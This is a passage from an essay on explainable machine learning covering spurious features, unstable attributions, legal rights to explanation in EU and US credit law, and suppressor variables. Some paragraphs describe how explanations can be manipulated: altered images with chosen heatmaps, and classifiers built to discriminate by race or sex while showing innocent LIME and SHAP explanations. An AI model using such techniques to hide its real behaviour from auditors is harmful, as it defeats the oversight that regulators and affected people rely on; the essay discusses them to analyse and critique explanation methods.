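The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier on a standard collection of nearly 10,000 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. Heatmaps, which mark the pixels that count most towards a prediction, showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph.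 When the tag was cut out, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

The heatmap suggested that the network relied on the written tag, and the edited pictures confirmed it. A written tag is also about as easy to spot as a spurious feature can be. The same team's network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make pictures square. People who looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object missed this, and it was found only after an algorithm sorted the heatmaps into groups.

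Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspects. So that they would know the right answer, they planted the features themselves, adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on a feature, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often the model switched its prediction to the class that had carried the feature in training. They classed a model as spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every feature.

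When images contained the tag, feature attribution methods highlighted it for the spurious models, but also for normal models that ignored it. The methods were poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

A developer who has never thought about tags may only look at images without them. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared explanations for spurious and normal models on such images, and concluded that the explanations gave no clear warning. Their results don't fully support that conclusion, because the explanations did differ in the tag experiments. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between explanations for the two kinds of model was only 0.32 to 0.42, at or near the level the researchers call weak. But a developer usually has only one model, and so can't make this comparison.

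They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features. These are the median ratings:

| Shown to participants | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
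|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the spurious model only when they had been warned and saw concept scores. Without a warning, explanations lowered its rating from 4 to a neutral 3. That helps somewhat, but a neutral rating seems unlikely to stop a hospital from using a bad model.

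Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain the information but people can't see it. They trained a second classifier to tell, from an explanation alone, whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right between 71% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With heatmaps, it did well even on some pictures that lacked the planted feature. This doesn't fully solve the problem for a developer who doesn't suspect a spurious model. For each planted feature, the classifier had learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal, and a developer who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for.

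A further problem, which Haufe and colleagues raise in the 2026 version of their paper, is that a feature with a high score may legitimately improve predictions. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction without being related to the disease. LIME, SHAP and many other methods assign importance to such variables. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether age is a suppressor or a spurious feature, and deleting it from this model would make the predictions worse.

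Testing the X-ray model on labelled images from a hospital that uses no tags would show a drop in accuracy whether or not anyone suspected the tag, but it would not show the cause. Pasting the tag onto other images identifies the cause, though someone has to think of the tag first. Explanations are most useful for suggesting possible causes between these two tests, and when nobody can get data from the new setting.

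They also work better when there are only a few possibilities to distinguish. Yeh and colleagues trained two models on pictures that had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the image and the other on the caption, and 16 people had to work out which was which from explanations. They were right 47% to 53% of the time with three general-purpose attribution methods, which is about chance, and 88% of the time with an explanation designed to measure the effect of each half. Each method was tested on only 32 judgements, but the gap is large. The successful explanation directly measured what people had to judge, while the general-purpose methods gave vaguer information.

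### Same prediction, different explanation

Researchers began to worry about the stability of explanations when they found how easy they were to change. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed photographs in ways that people could not see and that did not alter the predicted label. In a picture of a trailer truck, the region rated most important to the prediction moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Deliberate changes had the largest effect, but even after random noise was added, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000.

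Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone who alters an image can choose its new explanation. They altered a picture of a dog so that its heatmap looked like the heatmap for a picture of a cat, and altered another picture so that its heatmap spelled out that the explanation had been manipulated. The network's outputs barely changed. This worked on all six explanation methods they tried.

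A dishonest company could change the model instead of the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or sex but ignored both on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations looked innocent. One dataset covered about 1,000 German loan applicants, and a lender in a dispute with an applicant would have an obvious motive to hide discrimination this way. However, the classifier still discriminated against real applicants, so a regulator who compared approval rates for men and women would have caught it without needing an explanation of the model.

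### Is instability a fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues explicitly deny that the methods are broken. Many heatmaps measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. If that response differs between the original picture and the altered one, both heatmaps are correct and the network itself is fragile.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead interprets the same kind of result as a lack of identifiability. If an attribution were determined by the questions it is meant to answer, it would change only when the answers did. Since it changes even when the answers stay the same, several incompatible explanations must fit equally well.

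I think both are right about different questions, and a model with one feature shows how. [Income example follows.]

The model predicts a 30% chance of repayment for anyone who earns up to £30,000. Each further £1,000 adds 4 percentage points, until the prediction levels off at 70% for incomes of £40,000 or more. The explanation is a single number, the rate at which a small increase in income would raise the prediction, in percentage points per £1,000.

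One applicant earns £29,500 and another £30,500, and their predictions are 30% and 32%. The explanation is 0 for the first applicant and 4 for the second, in percentage points per extra £1,000. Both values are accurate, even though they look unstable, because £500 more would add nothing for the first applicant and 2 points for the second. A stable explanation would have to give both applicants the same number, and no single number is right for both. A value of 2, for example, would mean 1 point for an extra £500, which is too much for the first applicant and too little for the second.

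Yeh and colleagues have a measure for this kind of error, which they call infidelity. It is the average squared gap between the change in output that the explanation implies and the change that occurs:

𝔼<sub>I</sub> [ (I·E(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here f(x) is the model's numerical output and I is a change to the input. The true slopes have an infidelity of 0 for changes of £500 up or down, and a max-sensitivity of 4 within a radius of £1,000. The compromise has an infidelity of 1 and a max-sensitivity of 0. Stability and faithfulness conflict, and better software could not fix that.

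The instability disappears if both applicants ask instead what £10,000 more would do. The answer is 38 points for each of them, and that explanation is stable and faithful. So Ghorbani and colleagues are right if people want to know about tiny changes, and *Dead Salmons* has a point if people want an account of the output that doesn't depend on which side of a bend an applicant is on.

The conflict is worse where the model's output jumps. If the bank approves everyone with a prediction of at least 50%, an income of £34,990 means refusal and £35,010 means approval. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that no explanation can be stable at such a point if it has to change at least in proportion to the output. This is because the output changes by a fixed amount however close together the two inputs are, so the explanation must change by at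 least a proportional amount.

Stability alone does not make an explanation good. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that a system that gives everyone the same explanation is perfectly stable, no matter how wrong the explanation is. The bank could get the best possible score by sending its false letter about low income to every refused applicant. Sengupta and colleagues' reliability index, 1/(1 + average change in the explanation), has this weakness, and they present it as a complement to tests of faithfulness. Two of the high-scoring methods in their benchmark measure statistical association across a whole dataset. Their stability is unsurprising, since they do not explain individual predictions.

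Some instability is plainly a fault. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same applicant and the same model can produce different lists of features. If those lists conflict on the same question, at least one of them is wrong.

### What smoothing does

A common remedy is to average the explanation over many slightly altered copies of the input. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that this cut the max-sensitivity of a simple method from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They conclude that stability and faithfulness need not conflict. But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging can drastically reduce faithfulness. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), smoothing slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on traditional measures but raised it on measures that allow for noise.

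The income example suggests why the results differ. Averaging blurs the bend at £30,000. This makes the explanation worse for someone asking about £500, but may make it better for someone asking about £10,000. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the balance has to suit the task.

Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy calculates the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network, while the original network still makes the decisions. This makes manipulation harder, but the explanation describes a slightly different model from the one in use. Retraining the model itself to respond more smoothly avoids this problem, and Yeh and colleagues found that it made explanations both more stable and more faithful. It is also the one clear case where the same change serves both demands, because limiting how fast the output can change helps keep both predictions and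 explanations steady. The bank would still have to check that the smoother model predicts repayment as well as the old one.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of stability. It argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones even when nobody has defined precisely what they want to measure, because insights that hold across different methods are likely to be real. Agreement is some evidence, but different methods can be wrong in the same way. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, all four attribution methods highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

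### Saying what may change and what must not

A well-posed question about robustness specifies what changes, what should stay the same, and how much deviation is acceptable. "Is this model robust?" specifies none of these. The bank could instead ask whether the model's error rate rises by more than 2 points on next year's applicants. It can answer that question with next year's repayment records, without an explanation of the model.

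Specifying the change requires a measure of distance, since a change can only be called small relative to one. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that explanations obtained under one measure may not be interchangeable with those obtained under another, even when the classifiers perform about equally well, and recommends that researchers report which measure they chose.

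Deciding what should stay the same can be harder. Sengupta and colleagues want explanations to remain stable when a bank retrains its model and the predictions hardly change. That is reasonable if the new model works the same way. But if the new model uses postcode instead of income and reaches nearly the same decisions, the regulator needs the explanation to change.

A refused applicant cares about a different kind of stability. Someone who is told to earn £45,000, and spends a year getting there, needs the bank to approve them then, whether or not a slightly different applicant would have received a similar explanation. The bank can check whether its targets still hold by running each new model on past refused applicants, with their incomes raised to the targets it gave them, and counting how many the model would still refuse.

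## What the law demands

A refused applicant who spends a year raising their income to the bank's target of £45,000 may find that the bank has since changed its model. EU and US data-protection and credit laws require the bank to disclose certain information, but not to honour that target. The recipient, content and purpose of the information differ from one legal duty to the next.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it must contain | What it is for |
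|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (the EU's data-protection law), Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Contesting the decision |
| GDPR, Article 58(1)(e) | The data-protection authority | Everything the authority needs for its tasks | Enforcing the law |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | A business that uses a high-risk AI system | Instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits | Interpreting and using the outputs properly |
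| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on such a system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exercising their rights |
| US Regulation B | A person refused credit | The specific, principal reasons | Exposing discrimination and showing applicants where they fall short |

### A disputed right

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such decisions when a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. With contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds the right to information about the logic behind such decisions. But the right "to obtain an explanation" appears only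 in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and does not have the legal force of an article.

Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) cites Selbst and Powles, who found such a right in a plain reading of the text, and a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter and others that denied it existed. Such a right would require a bank to explain each refused applicant's own refusal. Otherwise, the bank could perhaps send them all the same general description of its scoring system.

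Official guidance was that companies should find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale for a decision, but did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) thought this left a lot of doubt about what companies had to do, and expected that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would have to settle it.

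### Ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of what the law demands in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret meant it didn't have to disclose anything further.

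In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company, which had scored CK and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, then declared that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert listed the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

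CK had good reason to want to check, because the information she received, like the bank's false letter, did not match the decision. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. It reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons. The explanation has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from this duty.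 The Vienna court could, however, accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

The ruling defines the problem fairly completely. A company must explain, briefly and in plain language, how it used a person's data to reach a particular result. To be correct, the explanation must match what the company did and enable the person to contest the result. The ruling does not specify how much detail a company can omit before its explanation stops matching what it did, and NIST's principles have the same gap.

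The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score, while a short account in plain language leaves her dependent on someone else to check it. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this. A company that considers information secret, or says it contains other people's personal data, must give it to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. But the ruling does not require anyone to audit explanations routinely. If the company claims no secret and sends a short, false account, CK still has to persuade the authority or a court to investigate it.

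Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score, and it was the phone operator that refused the customer, but the law can still cover the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

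### The AI Act's two duties

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and permits "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, if they meet certain requirements. Under Article 13, a company that sells a lending model to a bank has to make it transparent enough for the bank to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. Bordt and colleagues read a draft of this article as a duty of transparency rather than a duty to explain, and complained that it did not settle what interpretability requires technically. The adopted article has almost the same wording.

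Article 86 lets an applicant obtain an explanation from the bank if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a loan officer makes with the help of a model's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Companies that sell lending models do not yet have to comply with Article 13. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI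 built into regulated products. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements but covers only systems on the high-risk list, so a borrower who relied on it before December 2027 might have to argue in court that it already applied.

### Principal reasons in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, a lender must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be the specific, principal ones, and the lender cannot merely cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely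 to help. The commentary does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. These rules apply whether a person or a model makes the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, used to publish guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying their algorithm was too opaque for them to identify the reasons for its decisions. According to a bankers' association's summary, ICBA's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using AI* (2023), a 2023 circular said lenders could not simply use the checklists of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if these did not reflect the actual reason for a refusal.

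The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. But the circulars only interpreted the law, and the act and Regulation B remain in force, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to give the real principal reasons. US applicants have lost an official statement, written with such models in mind, that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The EU has a court ruling to that effect.

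### The same refusal in Vienna and Chicago

Suppose the bank's model refuses the same applicant in Vienna and in Chicago, and no employee reviews the decision. The model used the applicant's income, card debt and postcode. The postcode lowered the score most, followed by income, but an income of £45,000 would have been enough for approval.

In Vienna, a sufficient answer would contain:

- the personal data that the bank used, which are the income, card debt and postcode;
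- a plain description of how it used them, such as that it compared the applicant with past borrowers and lowered the estimated chance of repayment mainly because of the postcode and income;
- probably an example of what would have changed the result, such as an income of £45,000.

In Chicago, it would contain:

- a notice of the refusal, with the bank's name and address, a statement of the law against discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that enforces it;
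- the principal reasons, such as "location of home" and "income too low for the amount requested", or instructions for requesting them.

The answers are not interchangeable. The Chicago notice would probably fail in Vienna because it does not mention the card debt or describe how the bank used the data. The £45,000 target might meet much of the requirement in Vienna, but on its own it would fail in Chicago because it does not reveal the most important reason. A letter that gave income as the reason and left out the postcode would fail in both cities.

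Whether a lender may legally count an applicant's postcode against them is a separate question, but applicants can raise it only if they know that the bank did so. Other objections require different information. Someone whose income the bank wrongly recorded as £13,000 needs to see the data it holds on them, which a different part of Article 15 allows. Someone who suspects that the bank approved a neighbour with identical finances needs the neighbour's result, which neither letter contains. The expert in CK's case wanted her to have a list of other scores partly because such comparisons can expose an inconsistent rule.

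### When the explainer is an opponent

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in what they call adversarial situations, such as when a bank explains a refusal to someone who may sue. The bank does not want that person to find faults in its model, and it has too many possible explanations to choose from. A situation is cooperative, in their terms, when a developer explains a model to a colleague and wants the colleague to find its faults.

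They demonstrate this with ordinary data and standard methods. They applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction for one person. One version of SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while another method ranked the ninth highest. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a more complex model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even when their predictions matched. On German loan data with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual.

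The bank can therefore try several reputable methods and send the most convenient result. It does not need to rig its model, as Slack and colleagues did to fool LIME and SHAP. A customer who objects cannot show that the bank chose the wrong method, because there is no accepted standard for which method is right.

It can also choose the people with whom it compares the applicant. Bordt and colleagues show in a toy example that changing this reference group can shift almost all of the importance from one feature to another. Regulation B leaves a similar choice open. For lenders that add up points for each factor, the commentary accepts two ways of selecting the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant needs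 60 points to pass:

| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 21 | 13 |
| Card debt | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Postcode | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 58 |

The applicant lost 11 points on income and 3 on postcode compared with applicants who just passed, but 3 on income and 8 on postcode compared with all applicants. Both calculations are accurate and the commentary allows either, so a bank that would rather not discuss postcodes can use the first and put income at the top of its letter.

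Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. Even checking that an explanation is consistent with the model requires running the model on chosen inputs, and an examiner who can do that can test directly for discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator, but it helps an individual applicant less, because the applicant can't run the model and has only the letter.

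They also go too far when they call the ambiguity impossible to resolve in principle. An examiner can check each of the 100 counterfactuals, so the bank can only choose which true statement to send. Lawmakers can restrict that choice by specifying more precisely what the explanation must answer. The CJEU did so when it required companies to make clear which data they used, since a bank that sends a convenient counterfactual about income must still disclose that it used the postcode. Regulation B could do so by accepting only one of the two comparisons.

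### Actual reasons and good reasons

Babic and Cohen think the law needs the actual reasons for a decision, and they object that methods such as LIME and SHAP supply rationalisations instead. They compare these methods to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge denied parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of one as the reason. This fits the morning's decisions, but it may have nothing to do with how the judge made them. The prisoner might spend months earning a diploma for nothing, and lawyers might challenge a policy that doesn't exist.

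The main example is an imaginary law school that admits students by test score and undergraduate grades. A small neural network draws a curved boundary between admission and rejection, and the school explains it with a straight line that fits well near the average applicant. A student with a test score of 175 who relied on the line would think a grade average of 3.0 was enough, when the network required 3.4.

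A defender of LIME could reply that it would draw a separate line for that student. Babic and Cohen answer that students who compare notes will then find they were given different rules, and call such explanations "insincere-by-design". The charge seems unfair when the boundary is curved, because accurate local descriptions of a curve differ from place to place, though it would be insincere to present a local description as the school's rule. The complaint that these explanations give poor guidance still holds, because a student who hopes to raise a score by ten points needs to know how the rule works beyond scores close to their own.

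The school could avoid the problem by running the network on an altered application and reporting the result. Babic and Cohen direct their argument at LIME and similar methods, and they accept that letting people try different inputs has limited benefit. They propose a presumption in favour of interpretable models. They oppose a general ban on black boxes, partly because it could hold back innovation, but suggest that a ban may be wise in criminal justice and the allocation of donated organs, even if the models allowed are somewhat less accurate.

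Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, gives less weight to the actual reasons for a decision, arguing that the people affected want to know whether it can be justified under society's rules. A causal account cannot settle this, as Krishnan also argued. For Hadfield, "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification for refusing a loan, but race or a random number is not.

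Babic and Cohen reply that a respectable reason can hide the real one, as "leadership" reportedly did in college admissions. A judge might justify longer sentences for Black defendants by their lack of remorse, but never apply that standard to white defendants. Appeal courts review a judge's stated reasons without investigating the judge's mind, but Babic and Cohen say this is partly because people often don't know their own motives. Designers can choose a model whose workings anyone can read, so the law can require more of them.

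Three years later, two of the participants in this argument had changed their emphasis. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) hold that what matters to people is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation". They now treat appeal courts as a model to follow. They argue that a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney should learn whether the system gives proper weight to medical need and the chance of success, and whether the resulting distribution is fair. They still favour interpretable models for critical decisions where these are practical, but doubt that this approach can extend to large modern models or to data such as images.

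Their newer position fits medicine and public policy better than it fits current credit law. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and Regulation B requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered. Hadfield's sentence about profitability would not satisfy Regulation B, because it gives no specific reason. Even Hadfield accepts that causes matter when a rule makes them relevant, as the ban on racial discrimination does.

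Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the motives for a right to explanation require something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. This concern seems excessive for a points system, since a lender can read off how many points each factor contributed. It is more serious for a deep network in which the effect of a postcode depends on hundreds of other features. The law does not exempt a bank that cannot identify the principal reasons for such a model's refusals, so the bank may have to use a simpler model.

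### One definition or several

Hadfield points out that neither the GDPR nor a proposed Canadian privacy bill defined "explanation". The CJEU managed without a definition. It compared the GDPR's language versions and found that the word for "meaningful" suggested usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Polish. It treated these meanings as complementary, then based the content of the duty to explain on what people need to contest a decision. Gillis and Simons recommend a similar approach to the GDPR, arguing that the form of an explanation should depend on "who is justifying what to whom".

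A single definition would have made CK's case harder to resolve. She needed a short explanation without a formula, but an authority checking that explanation may need the formula and perhaps other people's scores. A definition written for CK would exclude much of what the authority needs. If it were written for the authority instead, the company could send CK a page of mathematics.

Leaving the term open also caused delay. CK had a final, enforceable decision in 2019, but the CJEU did not clarify what the company owed her until 2025. Legislators could shorten such disputes by listing insufficient answers and acceptable methods, as Regulation B does, without defining "explanation" for every purpose.

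Both credit regimes require the stated factors to be the ones the decision was based on. Neither CK nor the applicant in Chicago can tell from a letter whether it meets this requirement. An authority or court can find out if it has access to the model and time to test it.

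## Whether better methods can repair a badly posed question

An authority that catches a lender giving a false explanation may well demand a better explanation method, but how much a new method can help depends on what went wrong. If nobody decided what the explanation should tell us, there is no standard by which a new method could be better. Even if the question was clear, the answer may depend on facts about the world that the method never receives. Or the explanation may be accurate, and the mistake was using a model to predict this outcome at all.

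### Two rankings of the same features

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) describe a data scientist who wants to know what drives daily bike rentals. She trains a model on 731 days of records with 12 features, such as temperature, season and humidity, then ranks the features with two standard methods. One shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's errors grow. The other retrains the model without the feature and compares the errors. The rankings differ, and she doesn't know which to believe.

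Two methods can score the same feature's importance differently and both be right. Suppose a bank's data has one column for annual income and another for monthly income. If the model relies on annual income, shuffling that column makes its predictions much worse, so the column gets a high score. Retraining the model without the column barely affects its predictions, because monthly income carries the same information, so by this method the column gets a low score. Ewald and colleagues point out that no single score can show both whether a feature is informative by itself and whether it adds anything to the rest. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing such scores, treats this as a central distinction between methods. Making either method more precise would not resolve the disagreement, so the data scientist has to decide what she wants to know about the feature.

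Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, think that much of the field produces explanations without making clear what question they answer. They treat an explanation as a summary of a complicated function, much as an average is a summary of a long list of numbers, and they consider a summary useful only if it is clear which ordinary question it answers. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard, but feature attribution does not. Attribution methods are all meant to measure importance, yet they return very different scores, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. By contrast, when mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions of "computable", the definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea.

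### A feature that helps without predicting

Suppose we do settle on a question: which features have something to do with whether borrowers repay? Haufe and colleagues show why popular methods get this wrong, using an example small enough to work through by hand. The target Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

X₁ = Z + H₁

X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero. In one version, their variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation is 0.8.

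We can read this as a lending problem in which Z is whether the borrower repays, X₁ is income relative to the average, and X₂ is the price level where the borrower lives. Employers pay more in expensive towns, so incomes there are higher for a reason unrelated to repayment. Predicting Z from X₂ alone would be no better than tossing a coin.

Someone who knew only X₁ could predict repayment whenever it was positive, and would be right about 87% of the time. But the two kinds of noise tend to move together, so X₂ gives a good idea of how much of X₁ is noise. The best estimate of H₁ is about 1.01 times X₂, which is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations. Subtracting it cuts the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy to about 97%. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, the best linear model is

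f = 0.70 X₁ − 0.71 X₂,

and it predicts repayment when f is positive.

A borrower who will repay might have X₁ = −0.2 and X₂ = −0.9. Their income is slightly below average, which on its own suggests default. But they live somewhere cheap, where incomes are generally lower, and the model's output is −0.14 + 0.64 = 0.50, so it correctly predicts repayment.

The model correctly uses local prices, which are a suppressor variable, like age in the earlier blood pressure example. But anyone who read the two weights as showing what matters for repayment would conclude that local prices matter as much as income. Looking only at the top-ranked features would not help, because a suppressor can rank first. If the variance of X₂ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its weight would be more than twice that of X₁, and the model would be just as accurate.

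Haufe and colleagues turn the question into a requirement that they call the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if a feature gets a non-zero score only when the feature, taken by itself, has some statistical association with the target:

e<sub>j</sub> ≠ 0 ⇒ X<sub>j</sub> and Y are not independent,

where e<sub>j</sub> is the score of feature X<sub>j</sub> and Y is the target. A method with this property would have to give X₂ a score of zero.

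Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what common methods return for this kind of data. With the numbers above, the results are as follows.

| Measure | Income (X₁) | Local prices (X₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (LIME's weights are roughly proportional to it) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP scores for the borrower above | −0.14 | 0.64 |
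| Smallest change that flips this borrower's prediction | −0.35 | +0.36 |
| Accuracy lost by setting the feature's weight to zero | 47 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the feature | 47 points | 16 points |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 0.91 | 0 |

Only the last row has a zero for X₂. The methods that violate the property include gradients, LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance (the shuffling method from the bike example). They also include partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature, and three methods designed for neural networks (integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition). The result for Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, depends on what one treats as the payout to divide. Using a simple model does not avoid the problem either, since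 this one has only two weights, which form the first row of the table.

### Why the usual test rewards the error

Researchers usually check an attribution by removing the features with the highest scores and seeing whether the predictions get worse. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that 56% of recent explainability papers claim to test faithfulness, by far the most common kind of evaluation.

In the lending example, removing X₂ lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%, with or without retraining. Shuffling X₂ lowers it further, to 81%, because the model still subtracts a correction, but one that belongs to a different borrower. These tests therefore make a method that gives X₂ a high score look more faithful than one that gives it zero.

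Removal tests measure how much the model relies on a feature. A wrong answer scores well on them only if the question was about repayment. But if researchers use these tests to choose between methods, years of steadily improving scores will not bring them closer to answering that question.

### What changes once someone states the criterion

The Pattern method in the last row of the table comes from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe and others. It calculates how a feature varies with the model's output, regardless of the size of the feature's weight. For X₂, this covariance has two parts that cancel exactly. X₂ rises with X₁, which pushes the output up by 0.70 × 0.51, and X₂ also enters the model directly, which pushes the output down by 0.71 × 0.50. Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that give X₂ zero in this example, and all of them use the correlations in the training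 data. LIME and the gradient use only the model, so no refinement of them could tell a suppressor from a feature that carries information about the target.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended the idea to neural networks in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a small linear model such as LIME's. It then takes real training examples near the input and measures how each feature varies with the small model's output. They use that output instead of the true labels so that the explanation describes the model rather than the task.

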